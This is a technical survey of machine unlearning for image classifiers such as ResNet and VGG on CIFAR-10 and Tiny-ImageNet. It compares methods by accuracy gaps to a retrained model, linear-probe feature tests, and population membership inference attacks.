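# Comparing machine unlearning methods by accuracy, membership inference and cost across neural network architectures

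## The deletion task, the reference model and the methods compared

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen examples had never been in its training data. Cao and Yang introduced the term in 2015, and the subject has since become urgent largely because of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, but deleting a photograph from a server doesn't remove what a model learned from it. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) describes attacks that can expose this information. Some infer whether a particular record was in a network's training data, and others reconstruct what a whole class of records looks like. Unlearning is also useful when a training set contains wrong labels, or images planted to corrupt the model.

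*SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes image classification as the most commonly studied setting for unlearning. An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its behaviour depends on its weights, often millions of numbers that are adjusted during training.

### The data and the three models

The running example is CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, birds and cats. It contains 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, *MUBox*, 2025). Suppose a company has trained a classifier on all 50,000 training images and must now remove 5,000 of them. Those 5,000 images are the *forget set*, the other 45,000 are the *retain set*, and the 10,000 images that no model trains on are the *test set*.

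This split defines three models. The *original model* is the company's existing model, trained on all 50,000 images. The *retrained model* has the same architecture and training settings but starts from fresh random weights and trains only on the 45,000 retained images. The *unlearned model* is what an unlearning method produces from the original model, usually by briefly adjusting its weights.

Published image counts vary slightly around this scheme. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) first sets aside 7,500 of the training images as a validation set for choosing each method's settings, then uses a tenth of the rest as the forget set. For CIFAR-10, this gives a forget set of 4,250 images and a retain set of 38,250.

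### Why retraining is the reference

The forget set cannot have influenced the retrained model, because training never used those 5,000 images. No measurement is needed to confirm this, so most papers, including Fan and colleagues', treat the retrained model as the gold standard. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) calls relying on it common practice.

Retraining also shows how a clean model should behave on the deleted images. A classifier that has never seen a particular photograph of a cat will often label it correctly because it learned about cats from other photographs. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, give the example of a deleted photograph of a face, which anyone can guess shows two eyes without consulting the model. Unlearning only has to remove the information in the weights beyond what the retain set would have supplied. The target on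 the forget set is therefore the retrained model's score, which need not be near zero.

Strictly, though, there is no such thing as *the* retrained model. Training involves chance at several points. The software draws the initial weights at random and shuffles the images into new small batches on every epoch (one pass through the training data), and parallel hardware may finish its operations in a different order from run to run. Each random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, leads to somewhat different weights and somewhat different predictions. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, build this into their definition. In slightly simplified notation, let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the full training set, $D_f$ the forget set and $U$ the unlearning method. Then $U$ succeeds if

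$$U(A(D)) \quad\text{and}\quad A(D \setminus D_f)$$

have the same probability distribution over models.

The definition describes a procedure, so it is of little use for judging a single network. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that networks trained on the same data may have different weights, and that networks with the same weights may have been trained on different data. Comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model therefore compares a single sample from each distribution. The original model also varies with the random seed, and that variation carries over to the unlearned model. For this reason, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, train many original and many retrained models from different seeds and apply the unlearning method to each original. Cadet and colleagues use ten seeds in their main comparison.

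*Exact unlearning* makes the two distributions identical. For deep networks, the only known way to do this is to retrain the whole network, or the affected parts of a system designed for unlearning. *Approximate unlearning* only requires the distributions to be close, and the (ε, δ) definition, borrowed from differential privacy, quantifies how close. Most approximate methods have no proof of how close they get, so researchers have to test them.

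*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) reports two objections to using a retrained model as the reference. The first rests on a theoretical result of Thudi and colleagues that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce arbitrarily similar weights, so reaching weights that retraining might have produced does not prove that the forget set's influence is gone. The second, from Goel and colleagues, is that retraining with different settings gives a different distribution of models, so a method may score worse for failing to match one particular choice of settings. Both objections seem sound. They are reasons not to treat a match with the reference as proof of deletion, or a mismatch as disproof, but they don't provide a better standard.

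Kurmanji and colleagues argue that the right target for error on the forget set depends on the purpose of unlearning. Someone removing a harmful bias may want that error as high as possible, regardless of how a retrained model would score. For user privacy, they keep the retrained model's error as the target, because an unusually high error can reveal that an image was deleted.

### Random forgetting and class forgetting

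CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes, so a request to forget 5,000 images can involve two very different tasks. In *random forgetting*, the images come from all ten classes, roughly 500 from each, leaving about 4,500 per class. In *class forgetting*, they are all the images of one class, such as airplanes. After random forgetting, a retrained model still learns to recognize airplanes, and the forgotten images are unseen examples of classes it was trained on. If the airplane class is forgotten instead, the retrained model sees no airplanes in training, so nothing trains it to predict that label.

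*Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats these as the two main scenarios. For class forgetting, it also removes the deleted class from the test set, so test accuracy covers nine classes instead of ten. The published code for Fisher forgetting, one of the methods compared, removes the network's output for the deleted class, while the other methods leave the architecture unchanged.

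*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) includes an intermediate case, half-class forgetting, in which the retrained model still sees the rest of the class and the problem resembles random forgetting. Li and colleagues add forget sets made of the images with the lowest loss under the original model (their "worst case") or the highest. Loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct label. In the 2023 unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, the task was to delete people from a network that guesses age from faces. The organisers kept all of a person's images on the same side of the split, and the forget set was about 2% of the training data.

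### What the methods do to the weights

Ordinary training lowers the loss by gradient descent, which computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. Triantafillou and colleagues divide most of the competition's entries into an erase phase, which damages what the network has learned from the forget set, and a repair phase, which restores performance on everything else. Many older methods also fit this division, but only loosely, because a single step can do some erasing and some repairing.

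**Fine-tuning** continues training the original model on the retain set for a few epochs. It has no separate erase phase and relies on catastrophic forgetting, the decline in a network's performance on old data as it trains on something else. Graves and colleagues have a baseline called "naive retraining", but they describe a network trained first on all the data and then on the retain set, which appears to be fine-tuning rather than the retrained model defined above.

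**Gradient ascent and NegGrad+.** Gradient ascent reverses training on the forget set, so that each step raises the loss on those images. Papers often credit it to Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, whose own method applies a single gradient derived from a series expansion of the training run. Nothing in plain ascent protects the retain set, as *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) points out (under the name NegGrad). NegGrad+ adds that protection by descending on the retain set at the same time. With $L_r$ and $L_f$ for the average losses on the two sets, it minimises

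$$\alpha L_r - (1-\alpha)L_f,$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance.

**Random relabelling** gives the forget images random labels and trains the network on them as if those labels were true. Graves and colleagues call this method "Unlearning", which can be confusing. Cadet and colleagues draw new labels every epoch and train on the forget and retain sets together, whereas Triantafillou and colleagues train on the relabelled images first, then train on the retain set to repair the network.

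**SalUn**, by Fan and colleagues, restricts random relabelling to the weights that matter most to the forget set. It computes the gradient of the loss on the forget images and changes only the weights with large gradients. The default cut-off is the median, which freezes about half the network. SalUn also adds a loss term on the retain set, with its correct labels, to preserve general performance.

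**ℓ1-sparse unlearning.** Jia and colleagues fine-tune on the retain set with an added penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty pushes weights that are not needed to fit the retain set towards zero, which is meant to remove whatever those weights stored about the forget set. Their preferred version starts with a strong penalty and reduces it steadily, so that the later epochs mostly recover accuracy.

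**SCRUB.** SCRUB uses a teacher network and a student network that learns from the teacher's output probabilities. Both start as the original model, and the teacher stays frozen. Kurmanji and colleagues train the student to match the teacher on the retain set and diverge from it on the forget set, alternating an epoch of each because doing both at once made the loss oscillate. They finish with extra epochs on the retain set. A variant called SCRUB+R saves the student after every epoch, then returns to the version whose error on the forget set is closest to that expected of a model that never saw those images. It estimates the expected error from held-out images of the same classes, so it needs no retraining.

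**Bad Teacher.** Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues proposed this method in 2023. It trains a student network with two teachers. The student starts as a copy of the original model and learns to match the original on the retain set and an untrained network with random weights on the forget set. *RULER* (2026) uses the same name for a version with only the random teacher, in which the student learns the retain set from its true labels.

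**Fisher forgetting.** Golatkar and colleagues first assume that the loss is a quadratic function of the weights, in which case a single update can turn the original model into the one retraining would have produced. Real losses are not quadratic, so the method also adds random noise to hide the remaining difference. The noise is shaped by the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to each weight, so that it falls mainly on weights that matter little for the retain set. In the benchmarks of Jia and colleagues and Cadet and colleagues, "Fisher forgetting" means adding this noise to the original weights.

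**Influence-based updates.** These estimate directly how the weights would have moved had the forget set counted for nothing. In the version of Jia and colleagues,

$$\theta_u \approx \theta_o + H^{-1}\,\nabla \sum_i \left(\tfrac{1}{N} - w_i\right)\ell_i(\theta_o),$$

where $\theta_o$ and $\theta_u$ are the original and unlearned weights, $\ell_i$ is the loss on image $i$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. In the running example $N$ is 50,000, and $w_i$ is 1/45,000 for a retained image and 0 for a forgotten one. The sum therefore amounts to ascent on the forget set and descent on the retain set, rescaled by the curvature of the loss. For a network with 11 million weights $H$ would have over a hundred trillion entries, so Jia and colleagues approximate its effect instead of computing it.

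**Masked Small Gradients** and **Convolution Transpose** placed second and fifth in the 2023 competition. Masked Small Gradients computes the NegGrad+ gradient and resets the 30% of convolutional weights (explained below) with the smallest gradients. It then trains on the retain set, shrinking the gradients of the other convolutional weights to a tenth of their size. Convolution Transpose transposes the weights in the convolutional layers, which rearranges the learned values without discarding them, then trains on the retain set to repair the network. These names come from Cadet and colleagues. Triantafillou and colleagues list the second-placed entry under its team name, Kookmin, and leave out the fifth because they could not reproduce it.

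**Amnesiac unlearning.** Unlike the methods above, this one needs preparation during the original training. The owner records which images were in each batch and how each batch changed the weights; to forget an image, Graves and colleagues subtract the changes from every batch that contained it. The result is not what training without those batches would have given, because every later change depended on the weights at the time. It also suits small requests only. If 5,000 of 50,000 images must go at random and each batch holds 128, only one or two batches in a million would contain no forgotten image, and the subtraction would undo practically the whole training run. (The competition team called Algorithmic Amnesiacs used a different method.)

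**SISA** (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) is an exact method that also has to be in place from the start. Bourtoule and colleagues split the training data into shards, train one network on each and combine the networks' predictions by vote. Each network is trained on its shard one slice at a time, and its weights are saved before each new slice. Deleting an image therefore requires retraining one network from the last copy saved before that image was used. One of their set-ups uses 20 shards of 50 slices, which for CIFAR-10 would mean 2,500 images per shard and 50 per slice. A random forget set of 5,000 would then include images from every shard. The proper reference for SISA is a retrained ensemble of the same design, because a single retrained network may differ from the ensemble for reasons unrelated to forgetting.

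### Four families of image classifier

An architecture determines which weights exist and how they connect. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is the simplest of the four families. It flattens an image into a list of numbers, which has 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 image (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). The list then passes through fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the layer before. A first layer of 512 units has about 1.6 million weights. The design does not encode which pixels are neighbours, and if a cat is shifted a few pixels to the left, different weights process it.

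A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the image and applies the same weights at every position. A layer of 64 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, has only 1,728 weights, not counting a few constants. LeNet-5, which LeCun and colleagues published in 1998, is the usual small example. Its common modern form has two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, which hold the great majority of its roughly 60,000 weights.

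VGG networks, introduced by Simonyan and Zisserman in 2014, use the same design with many more layers. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers with 3-by-3 filters, followed by three fully connected layers. The original version, built for larger images and a thousand classes, had about 138 million weights, about 124 million of them in the fully connected layers. Versions for CIFAR-10 often replace those three layers with a single small one, which leaves around 15 million weights, nearly all convolutional. Results reported for "VGG-16" in two papers may therefore come from networks whose weights are divided very differently between convolutional and fully connected layers.

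ResNets, which He and colleagues introduced in 2015, add skip connections. A block of layers computes a correction $F(x)$ to its input $x$, and the skip connection carries $x$ past those layers unchanged, so the block outputs $x + F(x)$. According to Cadet and colleagues, skip connections mitigate vanishing gradients, the tendency of the training signal to fade as it passes back through many layers. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. Its only fully connected layer is the last one, which has about 5,000 weights when there are ten classes.

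Not every method works on all four families. In their original form, Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose act on convolutional weights, which an MLP doesn't have. Testing them on an MLP requires first deciding what the equivalent operation would be.

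## Accuracy on forgotten and retained data

Accuracy is the simplest way to compare unlearning methods, and nearly every paper reports it. It is the percentage of images in a set for which the model gives the correct label the highest probability. For a model with weights $\theta$ and a set $S$ of images $x$ with labels $y$,

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\theta,S)=\frac{100}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_\theta(x)=y\right],$$

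where $\hat y_\theta(x)$ is the predicted class and the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Applied to the forget set $D_f$, the formula gives *forget accuracy*. The retain set $D_r$ gives *retain accuracy*, and the test set gives *test accuracy*. With $\theta_u$ for the unlearned model and $\theta_r$ for the retrained one, the *gap to retraining* on any of these sets is

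$$\mathrm{gap}(S)=\left|\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_u,S)-\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_r,S)\right|.$$

The gap is an absolute difference, so readers also need the raw scores to see its direction. If the retrained model scores 58 on the forget set, unlearned models that score 48 and 68 both have a gap of 10, although the first has forgotten too much and the second too little.

Papers use "unlearning accuracy" (UA) to mean two different things. Jia and colleagues and Fan and colleagues define it as 100% minus forget accuracy, so a higher figure means more forgetting. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) uses UA for forget accuracy itself. Its retrained model scores 47.4, which would be 52.6 under the other definition. The gap to retraining is the same either way, but anyone comparing raw figures across papers could rank the methods backwards. The original model's row usually shows which definition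 a paper uses, because its forget accuracy on training images is near 100 and the complement is near 0.

Papers also differ in which images they use to compute forget accuracy. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) uses test images of the forgotten class, which is why its original model scores 93.98 on CIFAR-10 rather than close to 100. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* reports forget accuracy on both training and test images, and calls the latter "test forget accuracy".

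### The target under random forgetting

Retraining uses neither the forget set nor the test set. When the forget set is a random sample, the two sets contain a similar mix of easy and difficult images, so the retrained model should be about equally accurate on both. The target for forget accuracy is therefore close to the retrained model's test accuracy.

*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* reports an experiment in which a retrained model's accuracy on the forget set was far from zero. The model was a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of 100,000 small training images in 200 classes, with a random forget set of 1% (900 images, after setting some aside for validation). The original model classified 99.96% of the forget set correctly but only 59.64% of the test set, because it had practically memorised its training images. The retrained model scored 58.52% on the forget set and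 59.54% on the test set. That one-point difference is within the sampling error, which is about 1.6 points for 900 images.

The target for forget-set accuracy has to be the *retrained* model's test accuracy, because deleting data can make a model worse in general. When the same experiment deleted half the training data, the retrained model scored 49.35% on the forget set and 49.33% on the test set. The original model's test accuracy was about 59%, so using that as the target would have been about ten points too high.

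The table compares four methods on the 1% task. One is plain gradient ascent. ReGUn, the paper's proposed method, trains the model to treat forget images as the original model treats unseen images from the same classes. LUR is designed to reduce conflicts between the gradients of the forget and retain sets.

| Model | Forget accuracy | Gap to retraining | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
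| Retrained | 58.52 | 0 | 99.98 | 59.54 |
| Original | 99.96 | 41.44 | 99.98 | 59.64 |
| Gradient ascent | 99.72 | 41.20 | 99.98 | 58.85 |
| ReGUn | 60.22 | 1.70 | 99.74 | 52.37 |
| SalUn | 54.89 | 3.63 | 98.39 | 50.36 |
| LUR | 3.59 | 54.93 | 3.94 | 3.77 |

Gradient ascent made the model forget almost nothing. ReGUn's forget accuracy is close to the target, and SalUn's is slightly below it, by a small amount given that SalUn's score varied by about 2.4 points between seeds. LUR has the lowest forget accuracy because it damaged the model so badly that it now misclassifies about 96% of all images. Ranking the methods by lowest forget accuracy would therefore wrongly put LUR first and SalUn above ReGUn.

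ReGUn matches the retrained model on the forget set but is seven points worse on the test set. It also does eight points better on forgotten images than on test images, whereas the retrained model does about equally well on both. SalUn shows a similar difference of four to five points. The forget images may therefore still have some influence, with a general loss of accuracy bringing the forget score down to about the right level. Comparing a model's forget accuracy with its own test accuracy, as well as with the retrained model's score, can help detect this.

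The usefulness of forget accuracy depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data forgotten, the retrained ResNet-18 scores 94.28% on the forget set and the original scores 100%. An unchanged model therefore differs from the retrained one by only 5.7 points, compared with 41 on Tiny-ImageNet. A two-point gap is a good result on Tiny-ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it is about a third of the gap for an unchanged model.

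The link between a retrained model's accuracy on deleted data and its overall test accuracy also depends on deleting data at random. Dolgova and Stich deleted half the images in the couch class of CIFAR-100. A model retrained without them scored 72.1% on the whole test set but only 47.4% on the deleted images. It scored 49.6% on the couches in the test set, so test images of the same class gave a much closer estimate of its accuracy on the deleted images.

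### The target under class forgetting

Deleting a whole class changes the target forget accuracy to zero. The retrained model sees only images of other classes, and raising the probability of the correct class for each image lowers the probability of the deleted one. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* reports a forget accuracy of 0.00% for the retrained model in CIFAR-10 experiments that deleted each of the ten classes in turn.

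Those experiments kept all ten classes in the test set, so the retrained model could score at most 90% on it. It scored 85.16%, against 94.35% for the original model. In this set-up, the higher test accuracy is a sign of failed unlearning, because it comes from the model still recognising the deleted class.

A forget accuracy of zero is also easy to reach. Gradient ascent, fine-tuning and SalUn all reached 0.00%, but their retain accuracies were 55.30%, 86.37% and 99.70%, respectively. Gradient ascent badly damaged the model, but this is visible only in the retain accuracy.

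The target changes again under half-class forgetting, where the retrained model scored 90.62% on the deleted images. Gradient ascent scored 0.22%, about 90 points below that target, though this score would have been almost perfect if the whole class had been deleted.

### Matching retraining or minimising accuracy

In *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) aim to make the model perform as badly as possible on undesirable material, such as social bias or offensive content, rather than match the retrained model's score. Much like Kurmanji and colleagues, they distinguish this aim from unlearning for privacy, where the goal is to match retraining.

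Matching a retrained model and minimising accuracy on forgotten data can conflict sharply when the forgotten data is only part of a class the model still predicts. Cheng and colleagues study this case with CIFAR-100, which groups its 100 classes into 20 broader ones. Their model predicts only the broad class and must forget one of the narrow ones. If it has to forget couches, which belong to household furniture, a model retrained without them still learns from beds, chairs, tables and wardrobes, and would probably label many couches as furniture. A method that aims to match retraining would keep those correct answers, but one that minimises accuracy would train the model to label couches as something else.

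The case for minimising accuracy on the forgotten data is that retraining without those data may not deliver what the requester wants. A bias that runs through a dataset can survive the deletion of its worst examples because the remaining data also contain it. If the purpose is to stop a behaviour, a retrained model that still shows it is a poor standard for judging unlearning.

However, when an owner asks for an ordinary photograph to be deleted, there is no reason the model should then misclassify it. Kurmanji and colleagues warn that unusually low accuracy on forgotten data can also reveal the deletion. Pushing that accuracy below the clean level also tends to reduce accuracy on similar images in the retained data. The method of Cheng and colleagues needs a second stage to repair this damage.

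The target for forget accuracy should depend on the purpose of unlearning, and a paper that ranks methods by it needs to state which target it used. For random forgetting of ordinary images, there seems to be no good reason to aim for lower accuracy than a retrained model's. When a whole class is deleted, both positions set the target at zero, so the many experiments that forget one CIFAR-10 class cannot show which of the two targets a method meets. Both also favour low accuracy on mislabelled images, another use that Kurmanji and colleagues consider, because a good retrained model will usually classify a cat labelled "dog" as a cat, which is wrong according to the recorded label.

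### Equal averages and uneven damage

Two models can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes. Suppose the retrained and unlearned models each classify 58 of 100 forget images correctly. The accuracy gap is zero, but the models may both be right on as few as 16 images, in which case only one of them is right on each of the other 84.

Average loss has a similar weakness. In the second stage of their method, Cheng and colleagues first tried to improve accuracy on similar retained images while holding the average loss on the forget set steady. The average stayed steady, but forget accuracy rose because the loss on some forget images had fallen to almost zero while the loss on others had risen. Their final version therefore also penalises changes in the distribution of losses. It sorts the losses from before and after, pairs them in order and measures the squared differences (the Wasserstein-2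 distance).

Comparing predictions image by image would expose such differences, but some disagreement is normal even between good models. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* measured the divergence between the original and retrained models' predicted probabilities on each image. With 1% of CIFAR-10 forgotten, the average divergence on the forget set was 1.7 times that on held-out images, which neither model had trained on. For Swin-T, a vision transformer, on Tiny-ImageNet, the ratio was four. The divergence on held-out images is the baseline, and unlearning has to remove the excess on the forget set.

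Uneven errors matter most on the retain set, where high average accuracy can hide serious damage to a small group. Dolgova and Stich tested this with the couch experiment, using a ResNet-56 and averaging over five runs. They deleted half of the couch images (250 if all 500 were in use) and measured accuracy on the retained half.

| Model | All retained images | Retained couches | Deleted couches | Test couches |
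|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 94.1 | 95.2 | 79.0 | 58.6 |
| Random relabelling | 94.6 | 88.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 |
| SalUn | 94.3 | 81.2 | 67.2 | 43.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| Influence-based update | 99.6 | 74.6 | 70.6 | 32.0 |

The influence-based update's accuracy is 0.3 points below retraining on the whole retain set, but 25 points below on the retained couch examples. These examples make up only about 0.5% of the retain set, so misclassifying all of them would lower overall retain accuracy by about half a point. Fine-tuning loses nearly six points overall, but no more on the couch examples than on the others.

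All five methods also forgot too little, scoring about 20 to 32 points above the target on the deleted couches. Gradient ascent even scored slightly lower on the couches it was meant to keep than on those it was meant to forget, so a method can evidently reduce accuracy on similar retained data without fully forgetting the deleted data.

Dolgova and Stich explain the pattern with a simple model, linear regression with one deleted example. Let $x_f$ be the features of that example and $x_q$ those of a retained one. Every step of gradient ascent adds some multiple of $x_f$ to the weights, so it changes the prediction for $x_q$ in proportion to the inner product $\langle x_q,x_f\rangle$, which is large when the two examples have similar features. After squaring the error, the expected extra loss compared with retraining is approximately

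$$c\,\sigma^2\,\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels and $c$ depends on the deleted example and the ascent steps but not on $x_q$. Dissimilar examples are barely affected.

They derive a related result for random relabelling in logistic regression. With added training on the whole retain set, the unlearned model can, in the limit, agree with a retrained model on the retained examples, but it may still disagree on new examples that resemble the forget set. Retain accuracy could then look perfect, even class by class, while accuracy is still reduced on test images similar to the forget set. The proofs cover only linear models, but the experiments found the same tendency in deep networks. The largest differences from retrained models were on the retained and test images most similar to the forget set.

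According to the theory, the problem lies in the labels that unlearning assigns to the forget images, since random labels conflict with what a retrained model would predict. To fix this, Dolgova and Stich trained a small ResNet-8 on the retained images most similar to the forget set and used its predictions as the labels. This brought accuracy to 97.4% on the retained couches and 53.4% on the deleted ones, the closest to retraining of any method they tried. When they trained the small network on randomly chosen retained images instead, accuracy on the deleted couches fell to 20.0%, far below the target, while overall retain accuracy stayed at 99.4%.

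Accuracy on similar images is cheap to report. Cheng and colleagues divide the retain set into an "adjacent" part, related to the forget set, and a "remote" part containing everything else, and give results for each. The same division applies to test images. (Deletion can also affect the privacy of retained images, which accuracy does not measure.)

### What the internal features still hold

Most layers of an image classifier turn the image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer turns those features into class scores. Forget accuracy depends only on the predicted class, so it can fall to zero while the features still separate the forgotten class from the others.

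A *linear probe* tests for this. Gao and colleagues froze each unlearned model's feature layers, trained a new last layer on the full dataset, including the correctly labelled forget set, and measured accuracy again. They deleted one or more whole classes, using ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 for Tiny-ImageNet. The accuracies below are on test images of the deleted classes.

| Model | CIFAR-10, one class: model's own output | CIFAR-10, one class: probe | CIFAR-100, one class: probe | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes: probe |
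|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 94.02 | 75.00 | 66.08 |
| Retrained | 0.00 | 77.35 | 85.20 | 30.36 |
| Random relabelling | 0.00 | 92.49 | 79.00 | 57.82 |
| SalUn | 0.00 | 92.57 | 77.80 | 56.52 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 74.79 | 72.40 | 56.90 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00 | 67.09 | 67.20 | 54.68 |

After random relabelling on CIFAR-10, a probe (a new last layer) recovers 92.49% accuracy on the forgotten data, almost as much as in the original model, even though the method looks completely successful by forget accuracy. Gao and colleagues tracked one run in which the model was made to forget airplanes. Forget accuracy dropped to nearly zero within the first few iterations, while the probe's accuracy hardly changed throughout.

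The retrained model's probe reaches 77.35%, although the model's features come from training without the deleted class. Features learned from other classes are useful for new ones, and the probe itself is trained on the forget images. Probe scores should therefore be compared with the retrained model's score, and this comparison gives mixed evidence of leftover information. On CIFAR-10, random relabelling and SalUn score about 15 points above the retrained model, whereas SCRUB scores slightly below it. With one CIFAR-100 class deleted, all four methods score below the retrained model, so the probe gives no sign of leftover information there. The strongest evidence comes from deleting 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes, where all four methods score 24 to 27 points above the retrained model.

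Gao and colleagues trace the effect to the last layer. In a well-trained classifier, that layer's weight vector for each class points in roughly the same direction as the average features of the class's images. After unlearning, this alignment remained for the retained classes but broke for the forgotten one. The network still grouped the forgotten images together, but the last layer no longer gave that group its old label.

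To confirm that changing the last layer is enough, the researchers reran the methods with only that layer allowed to change. Random relabelling still reached a forget accuracy of 0.00% on one CIFAR-10 class, even though nearly all of the ResNet-18 was identical to the original model. Retain accuracy was 93.39%, slightly higher than when the method changed the whole network. Changing the last layer alone brought forget accuracy to about zero in most of the tests, but a method that removes directions from the feature space left it at 68.45% when forgetting three CIFAR-10 classes.

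They also propose a fix, which sets each class's last-layer weights to the average of its features so that a method cannot just turn the weights away from those features. They report that this consistently lowers probe accuracy below the retrained model's. Their CIFAR-10 results don't fully support this, since random relabelling with the fix still has a probe accuracy of 85.71%, compared with 77.35% for the retrained model. Another method, UNSIR, falls to 31.16%. It removes more than retraining would, and whether that is a success again depends on the target.

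*Are We Truly Forgetting?* tests features on a larger scale, with a ResNet-50 that must forget 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. It uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two networks arrange the same images in feature space, with 100 for a perfect match. DUCK, a method that moves each forget image's features towards the nearest wrong class, came within 1.1 points of the retrained model's accuracy on average, across forgotten and retained classes in training and test data. However, its features hardly moved closer to the retrained model's. On Office-Home, a separate dataset of everyday objects, the original model's similarity to the retrained one was 89.8, and DUCK raised it only to 90.7. Every method tested produced features more similar to the original model's than to the retrained model's.

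That comparison is weaker evidence against the unlearned models than it seems, because an unlearned model starts from the original's weights and some extra resemblance is expected. The original and retrained models were also already very similar. The perfect score of 100 comes from comparing the retrained model with itself. A second model retrained with a different random seed would score lower, and its score would be a fairer target. The paper does address the high starting similarity with a harder test, which deletes the ImageNet classes most like those in the dataset used for the comparison. With few similar classes left to learn from, the retrained model's features differ more from the original's, which makes it easier to detect a method that leaves the features unchanged.

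Both kinds of feature test are suited to evaluating the deletion of whole classes. Removing a few scattered photographs is unlikely to change a network's features enough for CKA to detect, and overall accuracy is also too coarse to show whether a model still retains information about a single image.

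## Membership inference with one attacker for all examples

A membership inference attack uses a model's outputs to guess whether an image was in its training data. It works because a network usually gives the correct class a higher probability on images it trained on than on new ones. Successful unlearning should remove this difference in probability for the forget set. The attack can detect any difference that remains even when every predicted label is unchanged, which forget accuracy cannot do.

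*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks on unlearned models into two groups. A *population attack* applies one decision rule to every image, such as "any image with a confidence above 0.99 was in the training data". A *per-example attack* fits a separate rule to each image, which makes it stronger but takes much more compute. Population attacks are common in unlearning papers, but the papers differ in which images the attacker learns from and how they score the result.

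### Building the attack

The most direct version compares forgotten images with test images. In the running example it has four steps:

1. Run the unlearned model on the 5,000 forget images and on 5,000 test images. Record one number for each image, usually the loss or the confidence (the probability given to the correct class).
2. Split both groups in half.
3. On one half of each group, train a small classifier such as logistic regression to tell forget images from test images by that number. A simpler option is to pick the threshold that separates them best.
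4. Apply the finished rule to the other halves and count how often it is right.

The split matters because a rule can pick up accidental differences between the images it was fitted to. Kurmanji and colleagues use this version with a trained classifier, and Goel and colleagues use it with a confidence threshold. When Hayes and colleagues tried several population attacks, the one from Kurmanji and colleagues performed best.

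The rule is trained on images already known to be forgotten, and a real attacker would rarely have that information. This is mostly an advantage when testing an unlearning method. Goel and colleagues argue that using the unlearned model's own outputs comes closer to a worst-case privacy analysis.

Another version trains the attacker without any forgotten images. Jia and colleagues take equal numbers of retained and test images and train a classifier to tell them apart by confidence. They then apply it to the forget set and count the images it labels as unseen. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) and *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) follow the same procedure, the latter with a support vector classifier.

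Comparing forget and test images can reveal any difference between them, whether the model's confidence on the forgotten images is too high or too low. Training a classifier on retained and test images only shows which of those two groups a forgotten image resembles more, and the classifier must assign it to one even if it resembles neither.

Shokri and colleagues introduced the oldest version, for machine-learning classifiers. It uses *shadow models*, which stand in for the target model. The attacker trains them on data similar to the target's, so it knows which images each one has seen. It then trains a classifier on their outputs and applies that classifier to the target. Graves and colleagues adapted this to unlearning by splitting the training data in two. They used one half to train the original model, from which they then unlearned the forget set, and the other half for the shadow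 models.

Shadow models let the attacker work without membership labels for the target's own data, but each one has to be trained. If they only go through ordinary training, the attacker learns how trained-on images differ from unseen ones, whereas the images under test have been trained on and then unlearned. In *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks*, Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025) say the comparison that matters is between a forgotten image and a truly unseen one.

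### Two ways to report the result

Papers that compare forget and test images usually report *attack accuracy*. Let $F$ and $T$ be equally large groups of forget and test images that the attacker did not learn from, and let $h(x)=1$ if the rule labels image $x$ as a former training image and 0 if it labels it as unseen. Then

$$\text{attack accuracy}=100\cdot\frac{\sum_{x\in F}\mathbf{1}[h(x)=1]+\sum_{x\in T}\mathbf{1}[h(x)=0]}{|F|+|T|}.$$

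Under random forgetting, the target attack accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. The retrained model has seen neither the forgotten examples nor the held-out ones, so the attacker should be unable to tell them apart. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports attack accuracies between 48.0% and 52.5% for retrained models on three image datasets.

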